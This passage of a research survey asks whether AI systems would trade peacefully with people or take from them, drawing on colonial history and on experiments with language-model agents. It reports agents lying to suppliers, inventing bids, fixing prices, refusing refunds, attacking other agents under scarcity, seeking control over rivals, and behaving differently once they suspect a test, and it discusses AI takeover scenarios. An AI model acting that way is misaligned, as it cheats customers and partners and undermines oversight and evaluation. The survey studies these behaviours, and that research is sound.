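Statistical studies of trade and war cover far more cases, though they concern relations between states. Many have found that countries that trade more with each other fight less often, but some have found the opposite. Martin, Mayer and Thoenig (2008), in *Make Trade Not War?*, suggest that the effect depends on who else the countries trade with. War between two countries disrupts their trade, so the more they trade with each other, the more they have to lose. If they can easily buy and sell elsewhere, they have less to lose and less reason to make concessions in a dispute.

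They tested this on more than 220,000 yearly observations of pairs of countries between 1950 and 2000. They counted shows of force as well as wars as conflict. The table shows their estimates for countries less than 1,000 kilometres apart, first under actual conditions in 2000 and then as if trade had stayed at its 1970 level.

| Trade between 1970 and 2000 | Estimated chance of conflict in 2000 |
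|---|---|
| As it actually developed | 4.46% |
| No growth in trade with each other | 4.81% |
| No growth in trade with the rest of the world | 3.41% |
| No growth in either | 3.67% |

Trade between neighbouring countries made conflict between them less likely, but their growing trade with other countries more than cancelled this benefit. Overall, 30 years of globalisation raised the risk of conflict between neighbours by about a fifth and barely changed it between countries more than 2,000 kilometres apart.

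The second effect is better established than the first. Martin and colleagues found that trade with the rest of the world raised the risk in nearly every version of their analysis. The benefit of trade between two countries disappeared when they compared each pair only with itself over time. It reappeared when they looked only at changes in trade with outside causes, such as European tariff cuts for poor countries. They suspect poor trade data for countries in conflict had hidden the benefit.

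This pattern supports Bales's worry about AI systems that can trade with one another instead of with people. But the data include only recognised states, which leaves out the Cherokee, and cover a period after European empires had conquered much of the world. The study also measures conflict, so it can miss the land that Native nations often lost in years when nobody was fighting.

### Where the comparisons break down

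People mostly live in peace with one another under conditions that may not hold for AI. They need one another's work, and their abilities are similar enough that, as Hobbes observed, the weakest can kill the strongest by trickery or by joining with others. Settlers were no more intelligent than the Native people they conquered, but they had advantages in numbers, weapons and resistance to disease. If those advantages were enough for conquest, a large gap in intelligence could leave people in a much weaker position relative to AI.

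Unlike settlers, however, AI systems don't have to eat, which may favour people. Settlers wanted the same soil and rivers as the people they displaced, because both groups needed food. AI systems might still need the land for power stations.

Moral feelings are another possible difference. In the discussion of *Consider granting AIs freedom* (Barnett 2024), the AI safety researcher Steven Byrnes argues that most people don't look hard for ways to cheat others because they have a strong inborn wish to fit in with their culture. He sees no reason to expect this of AI systems, so he thinks an AI that could get away with starting a pandemic might do so if it expected to benefit. Barnett thinks Byrnes has the explanation backwards. He argues that people had no instinct for contracts or property law, but adopted them because they worked and grew attached to them afterwards. He therefore expects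 AI systems with similar problems to adopt similar norms.

The colonial record partly supports Barnett's account of where norms come from, but it makes his conclusion less reassuring. Carlos and colleagues quote Alexis de Tocqueville's 1840 remark that nowhere was the love of property keener than in the United States. They show that settlers' property rights grew stronger while those of Native nations grew weaker. The settlers developed norms that worked well mainly for dealing with one another. In 1832 the Supreme Court ruled that Georgia's laws had no force on Cherokee land, but the removal of the Cherokee went ahead six years later.

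Barnett expects people to fare better than wild animals because they can negotiate, plan ahead and organise. Native nations could do all these things and still lost most of their land. He also suggests that AI systems might protect less capable agents because they expect newer systems to overtake them. The colonial cases offer no parallel, since settlers never expected to be displaced themselves. This expectation could give AI systems a reason for restraint if they saw protecting people as part of the same rule that would later protect them.

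Law could also work against people without violence. Owen Cotton-Barratt, replying to Barnett's 2024 comment, imagines AI systems that take over peacefully and then decide that people use too many resources. They reduce people's rights by legitimate means, cull the population, and leave a small number of people in something like a nature reserve. The idea is less far-fetched given that the United States created Native American reservations largely through treaties and acts of Congress.

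### Which cases to count

The conclusion can depend on which cases are chosen and how they are judged. The Canadian fur trade lasted for more than two centuries, so it could be called a success if judged by years of contact, but a failure for the same people if judged by land. Barnett uses his own life as an example, but it comes from a place and time with unusually good legal protection. Defenders tend to choose disasters because those are the cases people remember. There is no neutral list of meetings between unequal groups from which to calculate the chance that one with AI would end badly.

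Native nations did better when Europeans needed their skills, when rival powers competed for their trade and when war with them was dangerous. Their position worsened as these conditions disappeared, often while they were still signing agreements. This suggests that trade does not always protect the weaker side if the balance of strength shifts against it, and that a stronger party does not always attack as soon as it can.

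People build and train AI, which is an important difference from every group in these comparisons. The Cherokee had no influence over what settlers would want, whereas developers can try to give an AI system goals that include people's welfare, test it before release and retrain it if it behaves badly. Bostrom's sparrows are closer to our situation than any colonised people, because they planned to raise the owl themselves. Cotton-Barratt compares AI developers to people looking after a nursery of babies who, according to an oracle, will one day have enormous influence. Those people would have reason to raise the children with more than usual care, but they couldn't learn from the colonial record how well it would work.

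## Experiments and field trials with language-model agents

Researchers can rerun a situation involving language-model agents with one condition changed, which they can't do with historical events such as the meeting between settlers and Native nations. These agents are models such as Claude or GPT that have been given a goal, some tools and a memory so that they can act over many steps. When an agent could gain either by producing and trading or by taking from others, its choice is direct evidence about how AI systems pursue their goals.

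The evidence so far comes from fairly weak agents in low-stakes settings, and experimenters usually set the goal. If they tell an agent to make money, the fact that it pursues money shows little about what it would pursue otherwise. Its choice of method is more informative, because the instructions usually leave that open.

### Sharing a fishery

The best-known test of whether agents ruin a shared resource is GovSim, which Giorgio Piatti and colleagues released in 2024. *Theory of Scene* (2026) sets out the rules. For up to 12 rounds, the agents share a pool that can hold 100 units. Each round, every agent privately decides how many units to take. Whatever remains then doubles, up to 100, and the pool collapses if it falls below 5. The instructions tell each agent to maximise its own long-run harvest. The arithmetic is the same whether the pool is a lake full of fish, a public pasture or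 a river shared by factories.

Five agents sharing a pool of 100 units can each take 10 in every round, because the 50 units they leave will double to 100. After 12 rounds each has at least 120. If they all take 20 in the first round, the pool is empty and they get nothing more. If one agent takes 30 in the first round while the others take 10, the remaining 30 units double to only 60. To refill the pool, each agent must then take 2 units in the next round instead of 10. Over the two rounds, the agent that took 30 ends up 12 units ahead, and the other four lose 32 between them. Taking too much can therefore benefit one agent, but it destroys part of what the agents are competing for, as war does in Fearon's model.

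Most models did badly. Even the best one that Piatti and colleagues tested kept the resource going for all 12 rounds in fewer than 54% of its runs. *Bosses, Kings, and the Commons* (2026) attributes most failures to an inability to reason about the long-term effects of harvesting. If so, these agents were making a mistake that left all of them poorer, rather than profiting at one another's expense. A better reasoner might avoid that mistake.

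Agents in GovSim can talk between rounds, and in some versions they also get a hint about what would happen if everyone took as much as they were about to take. Piatti and colleagues found that both made cooperation more likely. Because one extra line in the instructions can affect whether a group destroys its resource, we shouldn't treat a survival rate as a fixed trait of a model.

*Draining the Energy Commons* (2026), which studies agents drawing on a shared energy supply, cites experiments in which stronger reasoning didn't reliably lead to cooperation, and in which capable models failed to coordinate even though they would have lost nothing by coordinating. It treats overuse as a coordination failure that defeats the agents' own goals. It also tests abundant supplies, and supplies that exactly match demand, to find when scarcity begins to matter.

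Scarcity is more severe in *Can Agents Adapt Their Institutions And Sacrifice Themselves During Collapse?* (2026). Five agents share a fishery and can pass laws, which they write as short computer programs and put to a vote. A law can fine agents for overfishing, move fish between them, or expel one of them. In one condition there are just enough fish for all five to survive, and in the harshest there are too few.

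The agents readily drafted laws that would have saved the group by removing someone, but they almost never passed them. The researchers also found that agents would sacrifice their peers and themselves while voicing ethical concerns, and that this willingness could be steered. This is some evidence against the idea that agents turn on one another as soon as resources run short. But refusing to expel anyone could doom the whole group, so the votes may reflect squeamishness or poor planning as much as concern for others.

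These games provide little evidence about unequal parties. In GovSim all the agents have the same rights to the resource, and they often all run on the same model. *Relational Priors as Convergence Pressure in LLM-Based Multi-Agent Systems* (2026), for example, used groups of three or five agents, each group running entirely on GPT-4.1, GPT-4.1-mini, Qwen-3-32B or Llama 3.3 70B. The researchers matched the models within each group because differences in ability might themselves lead to leadership or exploitation. That makes the results easier to interpret, but the dispute about AI and people is mostly about what happens when abilities differ. *Bosses, Kings, and the Commons* introduces a variant in which one agent has the formal right to take everything left in the pool, which is closer to the case that worries defenders of the last step.

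### When food runs out

In *Do Large Language Model Agents Exhibit a Survival Instinct?* (2025), agents live on a grid and die if they run out of energy. Moving uses 2 units, staying still uses 1, and reproducing takes 150. Agents can message, share energy with or attack others nearby. The researchers tested eight models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, including GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 2.5 Pro. They described the surroundings and the possible actions but didn't tell the agents to survive.

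When energy was plentiful, agents shared it and reproduced. Under extreme scarcity, several models killed other agents for their energy, with attack rates above 80% in the strongest models. The much simpler learning agents in Gathering also fought more when apples were scarce. But nobody had rewarded the language models for attacking in this world, so the tactic must have come from their earlier training.

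That training included many stories and games. A grid with dwindling food and an "attack" option looks like a survival game, and a model may play it the way people usually do. The design also favours conflict, because energy grows back but the agents can't produce more. They can only find it, share it or take it from another agent. The result is good evidence that scarcity can turn sharing into violence when production isn't possible, but weak evidence about what agents would do if they could produce more.

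*You Only Align Once* (2026) places 100 agents in a world where they must trade with neighbours to avoid starving. All of them need both sugar and spice, but half use up sugar quickly and the other half use up spice quickly. Once two agents have agreed on a trade, each can hand over the goods or break its promise. Agents can remember who cheated and refuse to deal with that agent again. A cheat gains one delivery but may lose a partner it needs to survive, much as attacking ends future trade in Salib and Goldstein's model. The design of these two worlds largely determines whether an agent gains more by trading with a neighbour or by taking its resources.

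### A year of selling drinks

An agent running a simulated business can make gains with or without taking from others. In *Vending-Bench 2*, a test by the AI safety company Andon Labs, an agent starts with $500 and runs a vending machine in San Francisco for a simulated year. It finds suppliers, bargains with them by email, sets prices and handles complaints. Some suppliers try to cheat it, and others go out of business. Andon Labs makes profit the agent's primary goal and tells it that it will be "judged solely on your bank account balance" at the end.

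A dollar from selling a cold drink therefore counts as much as a dollar kept by refusing a refund. Finding out how the agents earned their money requires reading what they wrote. Andon Labs' *Opus 5.5, GPT-6 Sol and Grok 4.7 on Vending-Bench* (2026) examines this text for six solo runs per model. It counts a false statement as a lie only if the model could see the true figure when it wrote the statement, or if the model's reasoning shows that it made the number up on purpose.

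Claude Opus 5.5, for instance, was paying $1.35 for a soda. It falsely told a new supplier that it was paying $1.00, a price it had asked its current supplier for but not received. The new supplier matched the false price. Compared with a sale at $1.35, Opus 5.5 gained 35 cents per soda and the new supplier lost 35 cents, though the sale may still have benefited both.

The table gives the average year-end balances of several models. The descriptions of their conduct come from Andon Labs and, for Claude Opus 5's invented bids, from TechRepublic's *Claude Opus 5 Vending Test Shows Profit-Driven AI Risks* (2026). The models could fix prices only in separate games against other models.

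| Model | Average balance | Conduct |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra | $15,515 | Never lied |
| GPT-6 Sol | $14,428 | Lied to suppliers and kept goods it hadn't paid for, but didn't fix prices |
| Claude Opus 5 | $11,182 | Invented rival bids, and proposed or joined price-fixing in all six games |
| Grok 4.7 | $10,537 | Lied to suppliers and rivals, and refused most refunds, but didn't fix prices |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | $9,235 | Lied to suppliers and refused refunds, but rejected price-fixing |
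| GPT-5.5 | $7,524 | Quoted true prices and never accepted price-fixing |

The most and least profitable models discussed here were both honest. Critics of the last step can cite Astra, which had an open-ended goal and did best through ordinary trade. But Astra might have earned even more by lying, and more capable models tend to earn more whatever methods they use. In Andon Labs' *Opus 4.8 on Vending-Bench* (2026), Claude Opus 4.8 showed none of the deception of earlier Claude models and made much less money than they did. It also lost to GPT-5.5, which was honest too. To measure how honesty affects an agent's earnings, researchers would have to run the same model many times with and without an instruction never to deceive anyone.

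Small differences in the balances don't mean much. Andon Labs gives Opus 5's average a margin of error of about $2,100 either way, which is more than its lead over Opus 5.5. The two models differed more strikingly in conduct. Opus 5 joined in price-fixing whenever it had rivals, while Opus 5.5 considered it about thirty times and rejected it each time. The models faced different rivals, whose offers may not have been equally tempting, but changes in training can evidently alter this kind of behaviour within months.

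### Rivals on the same street

In the competitive version, Vending-Bench Arena, several agents run machines at the same location. They can email and trade with one another, but Andon Labs scores each one separately. When GPT-6 Sol, Opus 5.5 and Grok 4.7 played four games against each other, their combined balance averaged $26,554, 22% less than the sum of their solo balances. The agents shared customers and had reason to undercut one another. Part of what sellers lose by undercutting goes to customers as lower prices.

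Price-fixing reverses that gain. The Ukrainian news report *Клод Опус 5 став "безжальним", керуючи торговельним автоматом* (Сизов, 2026) describes a game between Opus 5, GPT-5.6 Sol and the Chinese model Kimi K3. All three bought drinks for $1.50. Sol proposed that nobody sell below $2.15, then cut its own price to $2.14 once the others agreed. Opus's water sales fell to zero overnight. When Opus matched the new price, Sol complained to management and demanded a penalty.

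Suppose customers want 300 bottles. If all three sellers keep to $2.15 and share the sales equally, each makes $65. If one of them sells every bottle at $2.14, it makes $192 and the others make nothing, but customers save only $3. If real competition pushed the price down to $1.60, customers would save $165. The agreement harms customers, and breaking it mostly harms the other sellers. TechFeed, a Japanese technology site, reports that Opus 5 broke 11 agreements, Sol broke 2 and Kimi K3 broke 1. These figures measure how trustworthy the agents were towards one another, but breaking a price agreement can benefit everyone else.

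Some of the agents also tried to gain control over their rivals. Opus 5 started wholesaling without being told to, and offered competitors bulk discounts if they followed its retail prices. In Andon Labs' *Fable 5 on Vending-Bench* (2026), Claude Fable 5 planned to turn a competitor into a wholesale customer, "locking him into a dependent relationship where I control the supply chain". This is a small example of what Bales describes, where an agent wants power-over only as a means to power-to. Through this trade, the competitor might have got cheaper stock but would have lost the freedom to set its own prices.

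Fable 5 played five arena games against Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5. It started every price-fixing agreement but still finished behind both of them. Opus 4.8 accepted some of its invitations, and GPT-5.5 accepted none. In 24 further business simulations, Fable 5 formed cartels in 9 of its 12 runs and Opus 4.8 in 4 of 12. If the two models were equally inclined to collude, a gap at least this large would still occur about one time in ten, so these runs only weakly support the arena results. Fable 5 also sent about six times as many emails to other agents as Opus 4.8, which gave it more chances to collude, but the share of those emails that were about coordination was still more than double Opus 4.8's.

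Most of these agents knew the rules they were breaking. Fable 5 called price-fixing "unethical and illegal, even in a simulation" and later in the same run proposed it as "market stabilization". Yet it refused to commit insurance fraud even when Andon Labs tried to make it. Andon Labs speculates that the model avoids the misconduct that is easiest to detect rather than the misconduct that does the most harm.

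According to Сизов, agents could report one another to management, but management always sent the same noncommittal reply and never stepped in. Barnett's case for peaceful AI relies on laws that other agents enforce, and this arena had no enforcement. The cartels are therefore evidence of what some models do when only their values restrain them, not of how the same models would behave if a regulator could fine them or return the money to customers.

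Results from other simulated markets are mixed. In *Emergent price fixing by LLM auction agents*, three buyers and three sellers took part in eight-round auctions and could send messages. Every model tested used the messages to form cartels and enforce minimum prices, whereas GPT-5.5 and Opus 5.5 refused to collude in the vending arena. Either the models differ or the auction makes collusion more natural, and only running the same models in both markets could show which.

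A market can also work badly without dishonesty. In Magentic Marketplace, which Microsoft researchers released in 2025, some agents shop for customers and others sell for businesses. The best models got customers close to the greatest possible benefit, but only when the search system showed the models the right businesses. All the models tended to accept the first offer they received, which gave quick sellers a 10- to 30-fold advantage over better ones. A seller could therefore gain at the expense of its rivals and customers just by answering first.

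### A shop that gave too much away

The first problem in a trial with real customers was that people took advantage of the AI. In *Project Vend* (2025), Anthropic and Andon Labs let a version of Claude called Claudius run a small shop in Anthropic's office. Willison's *Project Vend* quotes the instructions, which told Claudius to generate profits and warned that it would go bankrupt if its balance fell below zero. In the first phase, Claudius ran on Claude Sonnet 3.7 and lost money, partly because staff persuaded it to sell them tungsten cubes at a heavy loss.

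In the second phase, Anthropic used newer models, added better tools and gave Claudius an AI manager. Discounts fell by about 80%, Claudius gave away half as many items, and the shop largely stopped having unprofitable weeks. Procedures helped more than the manager, which approved lenient treatment of customers about eight times as often as it refused. Anthropic suspects that many of the remaining problems arose because the models were trained to be helpful and so behaved like friends who want to be nice.

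Some of Claudius's plans would have broken the law. It was ready to sign a contract for onions at a fixed future price, which a 1958 American law forbids, and it offered an employee less than the minimum wage to guard the fridge. In both cases it dropped the plan when someone pointed out the problem. An AI can therefore harm people through ignorance while trying to trade honestly. Such mistakes are easier to correct than deliberate deception, at least while people are watching and the AI listens to them.

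Claudius ran on older models than most of those in the arena, and its customers were colleagues of the people who had built it. Because the settings differ in these ways, comparing them cannot show that agents are generous to real people and ruthless in simulations.

Agents are also still poor at starting new businesses. In Andon Labs' *Make Me a Million-Bench*, which began in late 2026, models from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google invent their own businesses and compete for real profits. The first 15 businesses had made 12 sales combined, and all were losing money, about $2,700 in total. An agent that can't yet find customers for its own products has little wealth to turn into influence over people.

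### Bargaining for someone else

The clearest evidence about unequal agents comes from Anthropic's *Project Deal* (2026). In December 2025, Claude interviewed 69 Anthropic employees about what they wanted to sell and buy, and each employee received an agent with a $100 budget. The agents haggled with one another on the company's messaging system, and no human approved individual deals. They agreed on 186 deals worth just over $4,000, and the employees then exchanged the goods.

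Anthropic ran the market four times in parallel. In two runs, every agent was Claude Opus 4.5, then the company's most capable model. In the other two, each person had an even chance of getting Opus or the much smaller Claude Haiku 4.5. People with Opus made about two more deals each than people with Haiku. For the same item, Opus agents got $2.68 more than Haiku agents when selling and paid $2.45 less when buying. The average price in the market was about $20.

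The same broken bicycle sold to the same buyer for $38 when Haiku represented the seller and $65 when Opus did. If the seller would have accepted $20 and the buyer would have paid $90, either price leaves them $70 better off in total, but the seller's share of that gain is $18 with Haiku and $45 with Opus. Critics are right that both people benefit from the sale, though defenders can add that the stronger bargainer takes more of the benefit without threatening or deceiving anyone.

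The people with weaker agents didn't notice. On a scale where 4 meant a deal was fair to both sides, they rated their deals 4.06 on average, compared with 4.05 for people with Opus. Of the 28 people who had Opus in one mixed run and Haiku in the other, 17 preferred their results with Opus and 11 their results with Haiku, a split that could easily be due to chance. If people dealing with much stronger AI systems were equally unaware, they might not object to terms that slowly reduced their share of wealth.

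Instructions made little difference. Some people had asked their agents to be friendly and others to negotiate hard. Sellers who wanted hard negotiation got about $6 more per item, but they had also named higher asking prices in their interviews, and the remaining effect wasn't statistically significant after Anthropic accounted for this. Buyers who wanted hard negotiation didn't pay significantly less. Wording can matter a great deal, as it did in the fishery, but the choice of model mattered much more in this office market. The participants were volunteers trading with colleagues, and Anthropic notes that it didn't make the market especially competitive. Companies bargaining with strangers might instruct their agents differently and care more about each dollar.

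### Agents that suspect a test

An agent may behave differently when it recognises an experiment. *AI开售货机一年 Claude猜考场排第12* (2026), from the Chinese technology outlet 新智元, reports that Claude Fable 5.2 realised it was taking Vending-Bench 2 and remembered details of the paper describing the test. It suspected that failing suppliers were traps and that customers' complaints were exam questions. It placed orders too small to qualify for wholesale discounts and came twelfth.

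A model's suspicion that it is in a simulation could bias the results in either direction. Fable 5 reasoned that it could skip a payment because the customers were only part of the simulation, so it may treat real customers better. Another model might behave well because it thinks someone is grading it. TechFeed reports that when Anthropic released Opus 5 in July 2026, the company's tests had found less deception than in its other recent models. Five days later, Andon Labs published its account of the model's invented bids and broken agreements. Petersson, of Andon Labs, argues that it isn't safe to dismiss misconduct because it happened in a simulation, since nobody has established that models can reliably tell a benchmark from real business.

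Even an agent that believed the vending test was real couldn't have seized its rivals' machines or prevented Andon Labs from switching it off. It could only give false quotes, withhold refunds and make price agreements. In Carlsmith's condition for attempting a takeover, *p* was effectively zero, so honest trade in these experiments doesn't show that an agent would still trade if it could safely take everything. The lies don't show that it would attempt a takeover either, since an agent may lie to get a better price without wanting to rule anyone. Researchers could learn more by giving the same agent steadily greater advantages over its rivals, with enforcement in some runs and none in others, and recording when it stops trading, though they could test only advantages that were safe to give it.
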